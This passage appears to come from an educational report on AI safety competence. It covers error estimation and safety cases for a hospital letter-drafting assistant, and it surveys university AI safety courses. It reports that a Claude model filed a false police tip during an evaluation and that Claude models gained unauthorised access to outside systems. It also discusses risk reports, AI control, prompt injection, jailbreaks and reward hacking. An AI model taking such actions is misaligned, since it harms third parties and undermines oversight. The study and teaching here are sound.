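The 0.6 in this formula has to be the pharmacist's success rate on errors that got past the doctor. That may be much lower than 60%, because an error that is hard for one person to see is often hard for another. If the pharmacist misses everything the doctor missed, all 38 errors remain.

A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose 75 of the 125 errors are false statements and 50 are omissions. The doctor catches 90% of the false statements and 40% of the omissions, or 70% overall. The pharmacist catches 80% and 30%, or 60% overall. Even if the two checks are independent within each type of error, together they miss 1.5 false statements and 21 omissions.

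| Pharmacist's check | Severe errors left |
|---|---|
| Catches everything the doctor missed | 0 |
| Independent of the doctor's | 15 |
| Weak on omissions, like the doctor's | 23 |
| Misses everything the doctor missed | 38 |

The doctor catches 70% and the pharmacist 60% in every row, so the hospital can't tell from those two figures which row it is in. It has to record who caught which error. If it plants 100 errors and the doctor misses 30, the student checks how many of those 30 the pharmacist caught. If the pharmacist caught 18, the rate is 60%, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 75%. At those rates, between 9 and 22 of the 125 errors would get past both of them.

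Two people who read the same draft and ask whether it sounds right will probably miss the same omissions. The pharmacist's check would be more independent if they listed the patient's medicines from the chart before opening the draft. A second AI model could also check the draft, but the student would have to test whether it misses the same things as the first.

### How many errors are tolerable

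The *residual risk*, the risk left after mitigation, is up to 15 severe errors per 10,000 letters if the checks are independent. Arithmetic can't determine whether 15 is acceptable, but it can show what a lower number would require.

If the pharmacist spends four minutes on each letter, checking 10,000 letters takes about 667 hours. The check prevents up to 23 severe errors, or one for about every 30 hours of the pharmacist's time. But that assumes 125 severe errors in the 10,000 letters, which was an upper bound. If the assistant's real error rate is 0.2%, there are 20 severe errors. The doctor misses 6 of them and the pharmacist catches 3 or 4 of those, which takes about 185 hours per error caught. An upper bound is a cautious figure for deciding whether a system is safe, but it exaggerates how much good a mitigation does, so students should do the calculation with both error rates.

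For decisions like this, British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In practice, they may stop when the burden of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. Someone still has to judge what counts as grossly disproportionate. The hospital has to consider what else the pharmacist could do with 667 hours, because on some wards that other work might prevent more harm than the letters cause.

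Fifteen severe errors is far fewer than the 300 that doctors' own letters would contain at a rate of 3%, but that comparison doesn't settle whether 15 is acceptable either. The 15 might fall mostly on patients who speak through an interpreter, who could be worse off than before even though patients as a whole are better off. Whether that is acceptable is partly a question of values, like the choice of what to count as a failure. The student's job is to tell the people making the decision how many severe errors are likely to remain, how uncertain that number is and who is likely to be harmed.

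### A false tip to the police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model left the name and contact fields blank.

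Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later, according to a TechCrunch report cited in Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The company told the police on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026), 81 days after the submission. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded.

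*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this and similar cases as having had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair, but the harm stayed small because the tip ended up as spam, an outcome Anthropic did not control. If the tip had included a name, a phone number and a plausible story, it could have occupied detectives for weeks before anyone at Anthropic knew about it.

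The hospital can estimate how many patients such a delay would affect. It sends about 55 letters a day. Suppose an update causes the assistant to omit a dangerous allergy from 2% of them. About 8 patients would be affected if the hospital noticed after a week, and about 89 if it noticed after 81 days. A monitoring plan should therefore set a target time for detecting a given fault.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic had already searched its records that summer for more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. A first scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts led Anthropic to three incidents but missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while gathering material for METR, a group that evaluates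 AI models, and it contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

Students can calculate how reassuring it is that the search found all four incidents. If a search has a probability *r* of finding each incident independently, the chance that it finds all four is *r*⁴. Setting *r*⁴ to 0.05 gives *r* ≈ 0.47, so finding all four is compatible with a search that misses about half of incidents. All four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, which makes them weaker evidence about other kinds of incidents. A company could learn more by planting varied fake incidents in its logs and counting how many the search finds, just as the hospital plants errors in letters.

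Anthropic responded to the October cases at several levels of the hierarchy. It notified the agencies involved and began changing how it trains its models. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that it also cut live web access for internal evaluations. Cutting access removes the hazard from those tests even if the new training fails, but it also makes the tests less like real use, which could make their results less informative. According to PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026), Anthropic also thinks clearer limits in the task descriptions might have prevented some of the failures, but it points out that people give models ambiguous tasks every day.

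The hospital needs its own response plan before launch. Somebody on duty must have the authority to switch the assistant off at all times, including on a Sunday night. The hospital should also store each draft with the letter it sent, because otherwise it can't work out which patients a fault affected or which family doctors to call.

### The safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use. The British Ministry of Defence's safety standard, Defence Standard 00-56, describes it as an argument "supported by a body of evidence" and ties it to a specific application and environment. A safety case for the discharge assistant at this hospital would therefore not cover its use at another hospital.

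Suppose the student wants to argue that no more than 15 severe errors per 10,000 letters will reach family doctors. The argument needs at least four supporting claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 125 drafts in 10,000 contain a severe error | No severe errors found in 300 letters, with an allowance for graders' misses | The 300 letters were unlike the hospital's usual ones |
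| The doctor catches at least 70% of severe errors | Errors planted in drafts on ordinary shifts | Doctors check less carefully as they come to trust the assistant |
| The pharmacist catches at least 60% of what the doctor misses | The same planted errors, counting only those the doctor missed | The pharmacist starts reading the draft before the chart |
| The hospital will notice if any of this changes | A graded sample every month | The vendor updates the model without telling the hospital |

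Setting out the claims shows how much the argument depends on each. If the doctor turns out to catch 39% and the pharmacist still catches 60% of the rest, about 31 errors get through and the argument fails, even though three of the four claims are true.

People are most tempted to neglect the third column. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. A teacher can guard against this by having students swap safety cases and giving marks for finding the weakest claim.

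AI developers have only recently begun to write anything similar. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong post, calls Anthropic's 2025 pilot report the first time a developer had made "something like a safety case" for a model. Anthropic's much longer *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers three kinds of catastrophic risk. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model in the Anthropic*, another LessWrong post, describes the part on misalignment as more formalised than the other two. That part covers models that, in high-stakes settings, pursue goals their developers did not intend.

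### Why METR agreed that the risk was low

A developer can argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe, that it is unlikely to try, or that safeguards would probably stop it. Anthropic uses all three arguments and divides its case on misalignment into eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Several others concern how likely the models are to be misaligned and how much harm would follow. Two concern safeguards, and one is that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic concluded that the risk was low.

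Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

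Anthropic and METR agree on the rating, but a student who reads only the rating will miss that their reasons differ. The reason matters because it determines how long the rating will last. A risk that is low because safeguards work well may stay low for a stronger model if the safeguards keep up, but when the risk is low because the model isn't capable enough, each new model weakens the argument. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its case that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

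The same goes for the discharge assistant, which can't order the wrong drug until the vendor connects it to the hospital pharmacy. The hospital would then need safeguards it had never had reason to test. A student whose argument depends on what a system can't do should therefore state which change would invalidate the argument and who will watch for that change.

The METR review is also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe it as relatively lightweight, so they did not inspect the safeguards themselves. Anthropic could also veto publication, although it redacted nothing and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions.

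Two METR reviews of a different risk, that AI systems will automate research and development, make a good comparison. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low, though a badly supported conclusion can still be true. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, drew on extensive non-public data. This time METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Students can mark each other's safety cases in the same way, with one mark for whether the conclusion is probably right and another for whether the evidence supports it.

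Ajeya Cotra of METR doubts that checking such arguments is the most urgent task. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are still too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should focus on producing new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. This worry is also reasonable when teaching safety cases, because a neat table of claims can make thin evidence look solid. The 70% and 60% figures in the hospital's safety case, for example, are assumptions until somebody plants errors on a ward and counts how many the staff find.

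## How existing courses are built

Advising the hospital took all three parts of safety competence, but few existing courses require them all. Some have students rerun published experiments on AI models, others consist mainly of reading and discussion, and a few introductory courses cover safety in a single lecture.

### Seven Wednesdays in Tokyo

Tan and colleagues taught their course at the Shibaura Institute of Technology in Tokyo. It compresses a standard 14-week elective into seven Wednesday mornings of three and a half hours each. In 2024, 35 students enrolled and worked in seven fixed groups. Many had used generative AI extensively but had little vocabulary for discussing its safety.

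The course has five learning objectives. By the end, students should be able to:

- explain basic machine learning and the building blocks of generative models
- describe how developers train these models and where failures such as hallucination come from
- distinguish the main safety concepts, including *outer alignment* (whether the goal that developers specify matches what they want) and *inner alignment* (whether the model actually learns that goal)
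- draft risk hypotheses, choose tests and propose mitigations in proportion to the risk
- present their evidence in a written report and a group talk

| Week | Topics | Student work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic machine learning | Reading notes |
| 2 | Neural networks and early generative models | Group discussion of how training works and goes wrong |
| 3 | Guest talk on building a transformer (the design behind current language models); overview of alignment | Preparation for the midterm |
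| 4 | Guest talk on agents and corrigibility (whether an AI system lets people correct it or switch it off) | Midterm presentations |
| 5 | Outer and inner alignment | Group discussion of methods for shaping a model's behaviour |
| 6 | Evaluation tools and governance; guest talk on agent safety | Preparation for the final project |
| 7 | Questions from the whole class | Final presentations and reports |

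A typical session opens with five minutes on the day's questions, then 100 minutes of lectures or guest talks. After a ten-minute break, the groups spend an hour on an assigned topic and half an hour presenting their answers and questioning each other. The last five minutes are a wrap-up. If every session kept to this plan, students would spend 10.5 of the course's 24.5 hours working in groups or presenting.

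Attendance counts for 20% of the grade, the midterm presentation for 30% and the final project for 50%. Students need more than 60% to earn credit, so nobody can pass without the final project. For the midterm, each team picks a specific failure, such as hallucination, and presents the risk, some plausible tests and one or two mitigations. The final project is a fuller plan on a topic the team chooses, with a talk and a report of more than two pages.

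All three parts of safety competence are therefore compulsory, but students only plan their tests. The course has no programming labs, because Tan and colleagues wanted students from different backgrounds to spend their time on analysis, group reasoning and communication.

The weekly plan has teams sketch an evaluation in week 4, but it doesn't list benchmarks and other evaluation tools until week 6, and it never mentions sampling or error rates. A team could propose reading 300 discharge letters without knowing what a clean result would rule out. Tan and colleagues intend to replace some guest talks with time for groups to rehearse one evaluation and mitigation plan from start to finish. That would probably help, especially if the scenario included results to interpret.

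### Capabilities first, safety second

Tan and colleagues start with how models work, then cover how they fail, and end with evaluation planning. The argument for this order is that knowing the causes of failures helps students predict them. A student who knows that a language model writes by predicting likely text can see why it invents court cases, and may guess that it will invent dosages too.

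Other instructors use the same order. *Safety in Generative AI* (Wang, 2025) describes a course at the University of California San Diego that begins with deep learning, language models and image generators. The course then covers risks, including jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safety rules), deepfakes and existential threats, and ends with watermarking, which marks AI output so people can identify it later. *AI Governance in Higher Education* also puts technical foundations first, although it is for future decision-makers. Its first part covers types of machine learning, model designs and the stages of a system's life, from setting a goal to monitoring.

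This order takes up scarce time in a short course. The Tokyo students reach alignment in the third of seven sessions, and some of the earlier material has little to do with the tests they will plan. The hospital student needed probability and a good sample but could have managed without knowing how early image generators worked. Tan and colleagues also noticed that students who missed an early session, or needed longer on the foundations, sometimes struggled to rejoin the discussion.

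An alternative is to move the basics out of class. BlueDot expects participants in its *Technical AI Safety* course to know roughly how developers train language models, and directs those who don't to a two-hour, self-paced course. Tan and colleagues plan something similar, with two or three short videos and a quiz. In autumn 2024, Stanford University's CS120 opened with the question of what "safe AI" means, followed by an optional machine learning recap.

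A course can even start with a failure. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes an introductory AI course at the University of Washington Bothell. In the first week, students play *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player is an AI that makes as many paperclips as possible. They then write two or three pages relating the game to ideas such as specification gaming, which means meeting a stated goal in a way its designers didn't want. Because the students pursue the goal themselves, they see how reasonable each step seems as they take it. The game needs no technical background, but it covers only one kind of failure in an invented world, so students would still need to look for that failure in a real system.

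Tan and colleagues taught their course in only one order, so its results can't show that capabilities should come first. For a mixed class, it seems sensible to teach each piece of theory with a failure it explains. For example, students could learn about overfitting when they study a model that did well in one hospital and badly in another.

### Coding or analysis only

Harvard's CS 2881R expects far more technical work. The 2025 version had 13 Thursday classes of nearly three hours, and students had to know enough Python to train a basic neural network. *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course* reports that 274 people filled in an interest form. The staff chose among them partly by their scores on "Homework 0", which asked them to reproduce a published result on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts misbehaving much more widely.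 The university's course evaluation, Harvard (2025), lists 65 students.

The midterm was another replication. Students chose one of five safety papers and recreated its result with a small variation, such as testing whether it held for a different model. For the final project, they had about a month to extend a replication or attempt something more open-ended. They worked mostly in groups of two to four and produced a paper of five to ten pages and a poster. One group listed on Harvard's student project page, *CS 2881 AI Safety* (2025), studied how a model can pick up another's hidden traits, such as a liking for owls, from data that looks unrelated, such as lists of numbers. Two other groups tried to identify an unnamed model from its answers to as few questions as possible.

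In most weeks, volunteers also ran a small experiment related to the lecture and presented it in about 15 minutes. For the security class at Harvard University, the proposed experiment had a red team collect jailbreaks while a blue team tested whether longer reasoning helped the model resist them. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, written mid-semester, the instructor Boaz Barak reported that the experiments were working well. The head teaching assistant also liked them, but thought students should get clearer guidance and some credit, because the work was substantial and ungraded.

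The best argument for having students run experiments is still that they must deal with awkward data, such as two doctors' conflicting grades, which they would never face if they only wrote a plan. Replicating papers also teaches them to doubt results. According to the head teaching assistant, many AI safety papers read as if someone tried something and it worked, and academics can help by finding out when such results fail to hold. Replications are also fairly easy to grade, because recreating a paper's main figure is difficult and staff can check it quickly.

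These benefits require money and staff time. The Harvard course offered to reimburse about $50 per group for the smaller projects and $500 for each final project. If 65 students worked in groups of two to four and spent the full allowance, the final projects would cost roughly $8,000 to $16,000, though most students spent much less. The Harvard staff also spent a great deal of time on the course. At San Diego, the company Thinking Machines gave students access to its model-training service. Wang's course page, *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI* (2025), says this access partly enabled the practical homework and projects. A Python requirement also excludes many of the people who will decide whether a hospital uses an AI tool.

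Students can run a test without programming. A group could write 50 questions for a chatbot, agree in advance which answers would be unacceptable, and grade the replies by hand. The Tokyo course could add this in a single session.

AI has also made programming less of an obstacle. In Pisan's second assignment, students had to decode a Morse message with no gaps between the letters, using only code written by an AI system. They then submitted a log of every prompt and a reflection on where they had helped or misled the model. *How I changed teaching after AI managed to do all my homework* (Kästner, 2026) reports that AI agents can now do every assignment in an upper-level machine learning course at Carnegie Mellon University. The Harvard course let students use AI as much as they liked and asked for more ambitious work in return. Easier programming favours hands-on courses, but it also makes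 finished code weaker evidence that a student decided what to test or understood the result.

### Checking what courses require

Brief course descriptions can misrepresent how much testing students do. Tan and colleagues say in their text that Princeton's COS597Q includes coding projects that replicate or extend technical safety papers, but their table lists only readings, presentations and a final talk, and they rate the course's structured technical practice as "Limited" there.

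Hazan's course page, *AI Safety & Alignment*, describes an advanced seminar with invited talks and student presentations on selected readings, and mentions no coding projects. The readings cover reward misspecification, attacks on models, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), economics, and criticism of the idea that AI poses a serious risk. Students need a solid background in machine learning to follow the readings, but they practise explaining other people's tests and don't have to run their own.

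A later Princeton course, *COS 598A* (Henderson, 2025), requires a project, done in teams of two or three and worth half the grade. Each team's proposal must state a hypothesis and name the data, models and measures the team will use, which is most of what an evaluation plan needs.

Tan and colleagues rate Stanford's CS120 as "Yes", meaning that technical practice is required and substantial. That looks too generous for the 2024 version. Students took a weekly quiz on the lectures and readings, reviewed two classmates' work for a tenth of the grade, and completed a final project for a third of it. The project could be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations, so a student could finish the course without testing a model. This choice makes the course accessible to people with different backgrounds, and writing a good policy recommendation is practice in arguing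 for a mitigation. Stanford (2025) required students to go beyond the papers in the curriculum, so even a literature review took some independent work.

Two other American courses got the same rating. Tan and colleagues describe Berkeley's student-led introduction to AI safety as combining readings and written reflections with two or three small coding projects. Carnegie Mellon's 15-783, *Trustworthy AI*, has assignments and projects on unfamiliar data, leaks of training data, jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data to change how a model behaves. Berkeley's format may be easier to copy, since small projects give beginners some practical experience without Harvard's entry requirements.

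BlueDot's course has a different format from all of these. It is free and online, and takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. Each of the six units consists of two to three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video call in which an AI safety expert leads a discussion among about eight people. The topics include evaluations and red-teaming, but participants who want to produce something must apply afterwards for a separate "Project Sprint". The course is meant to help researchers and engineers decide where to work. A survey of the field is reasonable for that purpose, but it would not prepare someone to run the hospital test.

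### Present failures or advanced-AI risks

Carnegie Mellon's course concentrates on failures that researchers can already produce on demand. MAIA's student reading group at MIT and BlueDot's list lean towards more capable systems. After an introduction to machine learning, the MAIA group covers forecasts of when AI might match people at most tasks, and then outer and inner alignment. BlueDot's list includes scalable oversight and *AI control*, which aims to limit the damage a model could do even if it is misaligned.

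Failures of current AI systems are easier to teach with than possible failures of future ones. If a system gives a wrong drug dose, students can see the error, count how often it occurs and check whether a fix worked. Neither they nor their teacher can test a future system to settle an argument about it. Students will also meet failures of current systems at work, whichever job they take.

However, future researchers need to learn how to deal with dangerous systems before one exists. If limited capabilities are the main reason that today's risk is low, as METR's reviewers judged, somebody has to work on safeguards before those capabilities grow. A course confined to today's visible errors might also lead students to think that better models will make the subject unnecessary.

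The two kinds of risk overlap more than the syllabuses suggest, because researchers can study some advanced risks in current models. For its 2025 class on scheming and deception, Harvard University proposed an experiment to show how impossible tasks or conflicting objectives lead models to lie. Claude models have gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, so a class on agents that overstep their limits can now use a real example. Such experiments can't show what a much more capable model would do, but they let students practise designing tests for future risks.

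Harvard's 2025 schedule went from jailbreaks and content policies to recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research), and later covered economic effects, emotional reliance on chatbots, military uses and possible futures in 2035. Before the course began, Barak wrote in *Call for suggestions* that he also hoped to draw on aviation, drug safety and nuclear arms control. Each topic got about one class, so most of the depth had to come from the projects.

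*AI Governance in Higher Education* avoids the choice by sorting failures by what goes wrong instead of by how advanced the system is. It distinguishes five types of operational failure:

| What is flawed | An example from medicine or AI development |
|---|---|
| Data | Training records that contain few patients from some groups |
| Goals | Past health spending as a stand-in for illness |
| Generalisation | A model that works in one hospital and fails in another |
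| Human use | Breast-screening readers who take the absence of an AI flag as reassurance |
| Oversight and governance | A false police tip that the developer doesn't notice for more than two months |

The examples here are mostly cases that have already come up, and they were easy to sort into the five types. That is a good sign for teaching, because students can apply the same types to a simple prediction model and to an agent. Different types also need different mitigations, since collecting better data doesn't stop a doctor from trusting the tool too much.

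The fifth type is too broad to be much help in planning a test. It includes weak monitoring, deliberate attacks, agents that exploit gaps in oversight and unexpected behaviour when several AI systems interact, which each need a different test. Many real failures also belong to more than one type. The health algorithm, for example, arguably had flawed data as well as a flawed goal, because the spending records reflected unequal access to care. A teacher could ask students to defend a classification and say what evidence would change their minds.

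### A separate course or part of another one

A lesson on AI safety inside a compulsory or popular course can reach students who would not choose an elective on the subject or could not get into one.

*In the Loop* (2026) is a lab in an introductory computer science course at Brown University. Students build an agent, a program that lets a language model use tools on their own computers. The lab includes a warning that an agent could delete all their data or upload it to a malicious site. In the last exercise, students study prompt injection, the kind of attack that the job applicant made with white text in a CV. Because they have just built an agent, they know where the hidden text enters and need no separate course on how agents work.

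Freire's *DATASCI 185*, an introduction to AI applications at Emory University, covers safety, alignment and the future of AI in a single lecture, lecture 24. The lecture compares near-term with long-term concerns and introduces the problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A single lecture can teach some vocabulary, but it leaves little time for students to look for a failure themselves.

Short lessons are usually the only realistic option in schools. The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Teaching AI safety* (2025) describes three sets of materials from Experience AI, a programme the foundation created with Google DeepMind. In December 2024, eight computer science teachers in Romania tried the materials with about 340 pupils aged 13 to 18. The lessons used short videos, discussions and activities without computers to cover protecting personal data, spotting fake news and using AI tools responsibly.

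In one activity, pupils pretended to be the creators of an AI app and thought about which safety features to include, which is simple practice in proposing mitigations. Spotting fake news is less relevant, because a pupil can learn to distrust a suspicious article without learning how AI systems fail. Most of the pupils in the focus groups admitted to using language models for most of their homework, so they could also bring in a chatbot's answer, check each claim against the textbook and compare the errors they found.

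The main risk of adding material to an existing course is that it gets dropped. Pisan planned to have students build a language model from scratch in weeks 5 to 8 of a ten-week course, so that they would understand the tool they had to use. When class time ran short, Pisan used it for team projects and made the language model optional reading. The paperclip assignment stayed in the course, perhaps because it came in the first week and took little class time.

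Safety competence may be harder than ethics to teach in short lessons. A class can discuss whether a hiring model is fair in an hour, but planning a test, running it and interpreting the result takes longer. A department that relies on short lessons would have to spread these steps over several weeks or courses, and someone would have to check that they fit together.

Separate courses leave gaps too. Hazan excluded fairness from the Princeton seminar because other courses cover it. A student who took only the seminar might never learn to compare how a model treats two groups, which is one of the more useful tests for an employer or a hospital.

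The two arrangements can be combined. A compulsory course could include a lab like Brown's, and students who wanted to test systems professionally could then take an elective.

### Stable principles or weekly new papers

The syllabus of Harvard's course changed within a year, between its first and second versions. Barak (2026) publishes students' notes on the lectures. In 2025, the second class was about how developers train language models. In 2026, a lecture on AI's hacking abilities came second and training came third. Recursive self-improvement moved up from the sixth class to the fourth, and economics moved from October 30 to October 1. The sixth lecture in 2026 covered grading and reward hacking.

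Guest speakers make it easier to keep a course current, but they can also make it less coherent. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak describes trying to avoid a series of "canned talks" and to make each lecture fit with what students have already seen.

Henderson's course at Princeton is built around recent papers. Two panels meet each week, each with one presenter, two proponents of a paper and two critics. Critics who find the experiments unconvincing have to say which experiments are missing. The rest of the class scores the paper before and after the debate on the scale that conference reviewers use. The debates count for 35% of the grade and participation for 15%. One week covers evaluation and red-teaming, and its suggested readings include papers on statistical error and on safety cases.

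This is good training for judging other people's evidence. Asking for the missing experiment is close to planning an evaluation, and students can practise it without a computing budget. However, the critics are looking for flaws in a paper, and someone good at that may still miss a wrong dose in a letter.

Mathematical courses start from results that don't depend on the latest model. Roth, in *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, lists topics for a graduate course at the University of Pennsylvania, beginning with how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, which raises exactly this problem. Suppose three raters rank the answers A, B and C:

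| Rater | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If a developer gives each answer a single score, no set of scores can agree with all three majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. Neither more data from the same raters nor a better model would help.

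The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course in Toronto, also emphasises theory. A late session covers mathematical models of agents, including why an agent might seek power or resist correction. The whole grade comes from a project, which students present in the last two weeks.

Theory stays useful for a long time, and it can save students from trying to fix unfixable problems. But it applies only where its assumptions hold, and it rarely shows which failures a particular product has. Students need recent evidence for that. If a course had used the experiment on Claude Fable 5.1 to teach that mentioning a benchmark hardly changes a model's behaviour, it would have been out of date one version later.

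The topics in Kästner's course have changed along with AI tools, but Kästner has barely changed the learning goals, which include weighing engineering tradeoffs and anticipating and reducing risks. A safety course could likewise keep the rule of three and the habit of setting a pass mark in advance, but give students new systems to test each year.

### What students have to practise

The table below covers the work each course assigns. Reading about a failure doesn't count as practice in recognising one. The entries for Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon are less certain than the others because they rely on short descriptions by Tan and colleagues.

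| Course or design | Recognising failures | Planning and running tests | Proposing mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shibaura, seven-week course | Partly: teams choose and analyse a known failure | Planning only | Yes, with reasons |
| Harvard CS 2881R (2025) | Partly: students reproduce known failures | Yes, both | Depends on the project |
| Stanford CS120 (2024) | Depends on the project | Only if the project is an experiment | Depends on the project |
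| Princeton COS597Q (2023) | No: presentations on readings | No | No |
| Princeton COS 598A (2025) | Partly: students look for flaws in papers | Yes, in the project | Depends on the project |
| Berkeley, student-led course | Probably, in small coding projects | Probably, on a small scale | Unclear |
| Carnegie Mellon 15-783 | Probably, in assignments | Probably, but varies by section | Probably, but varies by section |
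| BlueDot, technical course | Discussion only | Only in the separate project sprint | Discussion only |
| *AI Governance in Higher Education* (proposed course) | Yes: students diagnose risks in cases | Not a main aim | Partly, through governance and policy exercises |
| Experience AI safety lessons | Partly: pupils check information | No | Yes, in a simple form |

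## How learning is assessed and what the results show

Students can practise a skill without getting better at it. A hospital that asks a graduate of a safety course to vet its AI assistant needs to know whether that person can spot a wrong dose, plan a test and defend a mitigation. Most published results instead show whether students liked the course or thought they had learned something, which is easier to measure.

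### What different kinds of evidence can establish

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction ratings | Students liked the course | Whether they learned anything |
| Self-report | Students believe they learned | Whether they are right |
| Knowledge test | Students can recall or explain the material | Whether they can use it on a real system |
| Graded work on unseen cases | Students can find a fault, or plan a test, that nobody has shown them | Whether they would do it on a busy day without a prompt |
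| Conduct at work | People check and test AI systems in their jobs | Whether the course is the reason |

The evidence in the lower rows is closer to what the hospital needs to know, but it is harder to collect. Self-report is still useful because students know best whether the pace was too fast, and a course they all hate won't last long. But students who don't know what a good test looks like can't reliably judge whether they can design one.

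Assessments have to use unseen cases because students can memorise the ones from class. If a class has practised on discharge letters, the teacher could set an AI-written summary of a tenancy agreement that leaves out a clause. A student who finds the omission shows *transfer*, which means correctly applying what they learned in one setting to another.

If teachers test students only at the end of a course, they can't tell how much the students could already do. Testing at the start as well shows the change, but the course may not have caused it, since students may spend the same months using chatbots and running into errors on their own. To find out whether the course made the difference, teachers also need to test similar people who did not take it. An oversubscribed course could admit students by lottery, test all applicants, and teach the others the following term.

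### Scoring a recognition test

Suppose a teacher gives students 40 AI outputs in random order, along with the records needed to check them. Twenty of the outputs contain a planted fault and the other 20 are sound. Students flag the outputs they think are faulty. Each student's score is the *hit rate*, the share of faulty outputs they flag, minus the *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound outputs they flag.

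| Student | Faulty outputs flagged | Sound outputs flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Flags nothing | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Fairly alert | 14 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5 |
| Very cautious about flagging | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |

If a teacher counts only the faults caught, a student who flags everything gets full marks. Subtracting the false alarm rate from the rate of faults caught removes that reward, and a student who flags at random will score about zero on average. But two students can get the same score if one catches more faults and also raises more false alarms. A hospital where a missed fault can injure a patient and a false alarm wastes a minute would prefer the student who catches more faults. The teacher should therefore report both rates as well as the score.

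Forty outputs are too few to rank individuals. The 95% confidence interval for the alert student's score runs from about 0.23 to 0.77, so the teacher can't be confident that this student is better than a classmate who scored 0.3. Averaging the scores of a class of 25 reduces this chance variation to about 0.05 either way, but any oddities in the 40 outputs will affect all 25 scores.

Students should also write a few words on what is wrong with each output they flag. Otherwise a student who dislikes the tone of a letter gets credit for catching its wrong dose. If the teacher counts a hit only when the student identifies the fault, someone who flags everything without identifying any faults scores −1. When a student finds a real error in an output the teacher thought was sound, the student deserves credit and the teacher should correct the answer key.

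To measure learning, the teacher needs two sets of outputs. Half the class takes set A before the course and set B after it, and the other half takes them in the opposite order. If everyone took A first and B was easier, the class would appear to have improved. Both sets should include omissions as well as false statements.

Faults are much rarer in most workplaces than in a test where half the outputs are faulty. Suppose 10 of 1,000 letters contain a serious fault and the alert student keeps the same rates. The student flags 7 of the faulty letters and 198 of the 990 sound ones, so only about 3% of the flags are correct, and colleagues would soon stop listening. People may also look less carefully when faults are rare. To find out how a student would do on a ward, a teacher could add a long, dull set with only two or three faults, but would need many students to get a useful estimate because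 each would see so few faults.

### Marking a test plan

A plan for testing an AI system has no answer key. The Tokyo course's grading criteria are a sensible start, but two markers can still disagree about what counts as a suitable evaluation method unless they have a description of weak and strong work. A rubric for the discharge assistant might look like this:

| Criterion | 0 marks | 1 mark | 2 marks |
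|---|---|---|---|
| Risk hypothesis | "The letters may be unreliable" | Names a failure | Names a failure, when it is likely and whom it could harm |
| Choice of cases | No method | Random sample, but only of routine patients | Sample resembles real use, and the plan states whom it leaves out |
| Measure and pass mark | None | A pass mark, but a vague definition of an error | Both fixed in advance, with the norm behind them |
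| Reading the result | Treats a clean result as proof of safety | Gives an error rate without its uncertainty | Gives an upper bound and allows for errors the graders miss |
| Mitigation | "Staff will take care" | A specific change | A specific change, its expected effect and a way to check it |
| Residual risk | Not mentioned | States that some risk remains | Estimates how many errors remain and who is likely to bear them |

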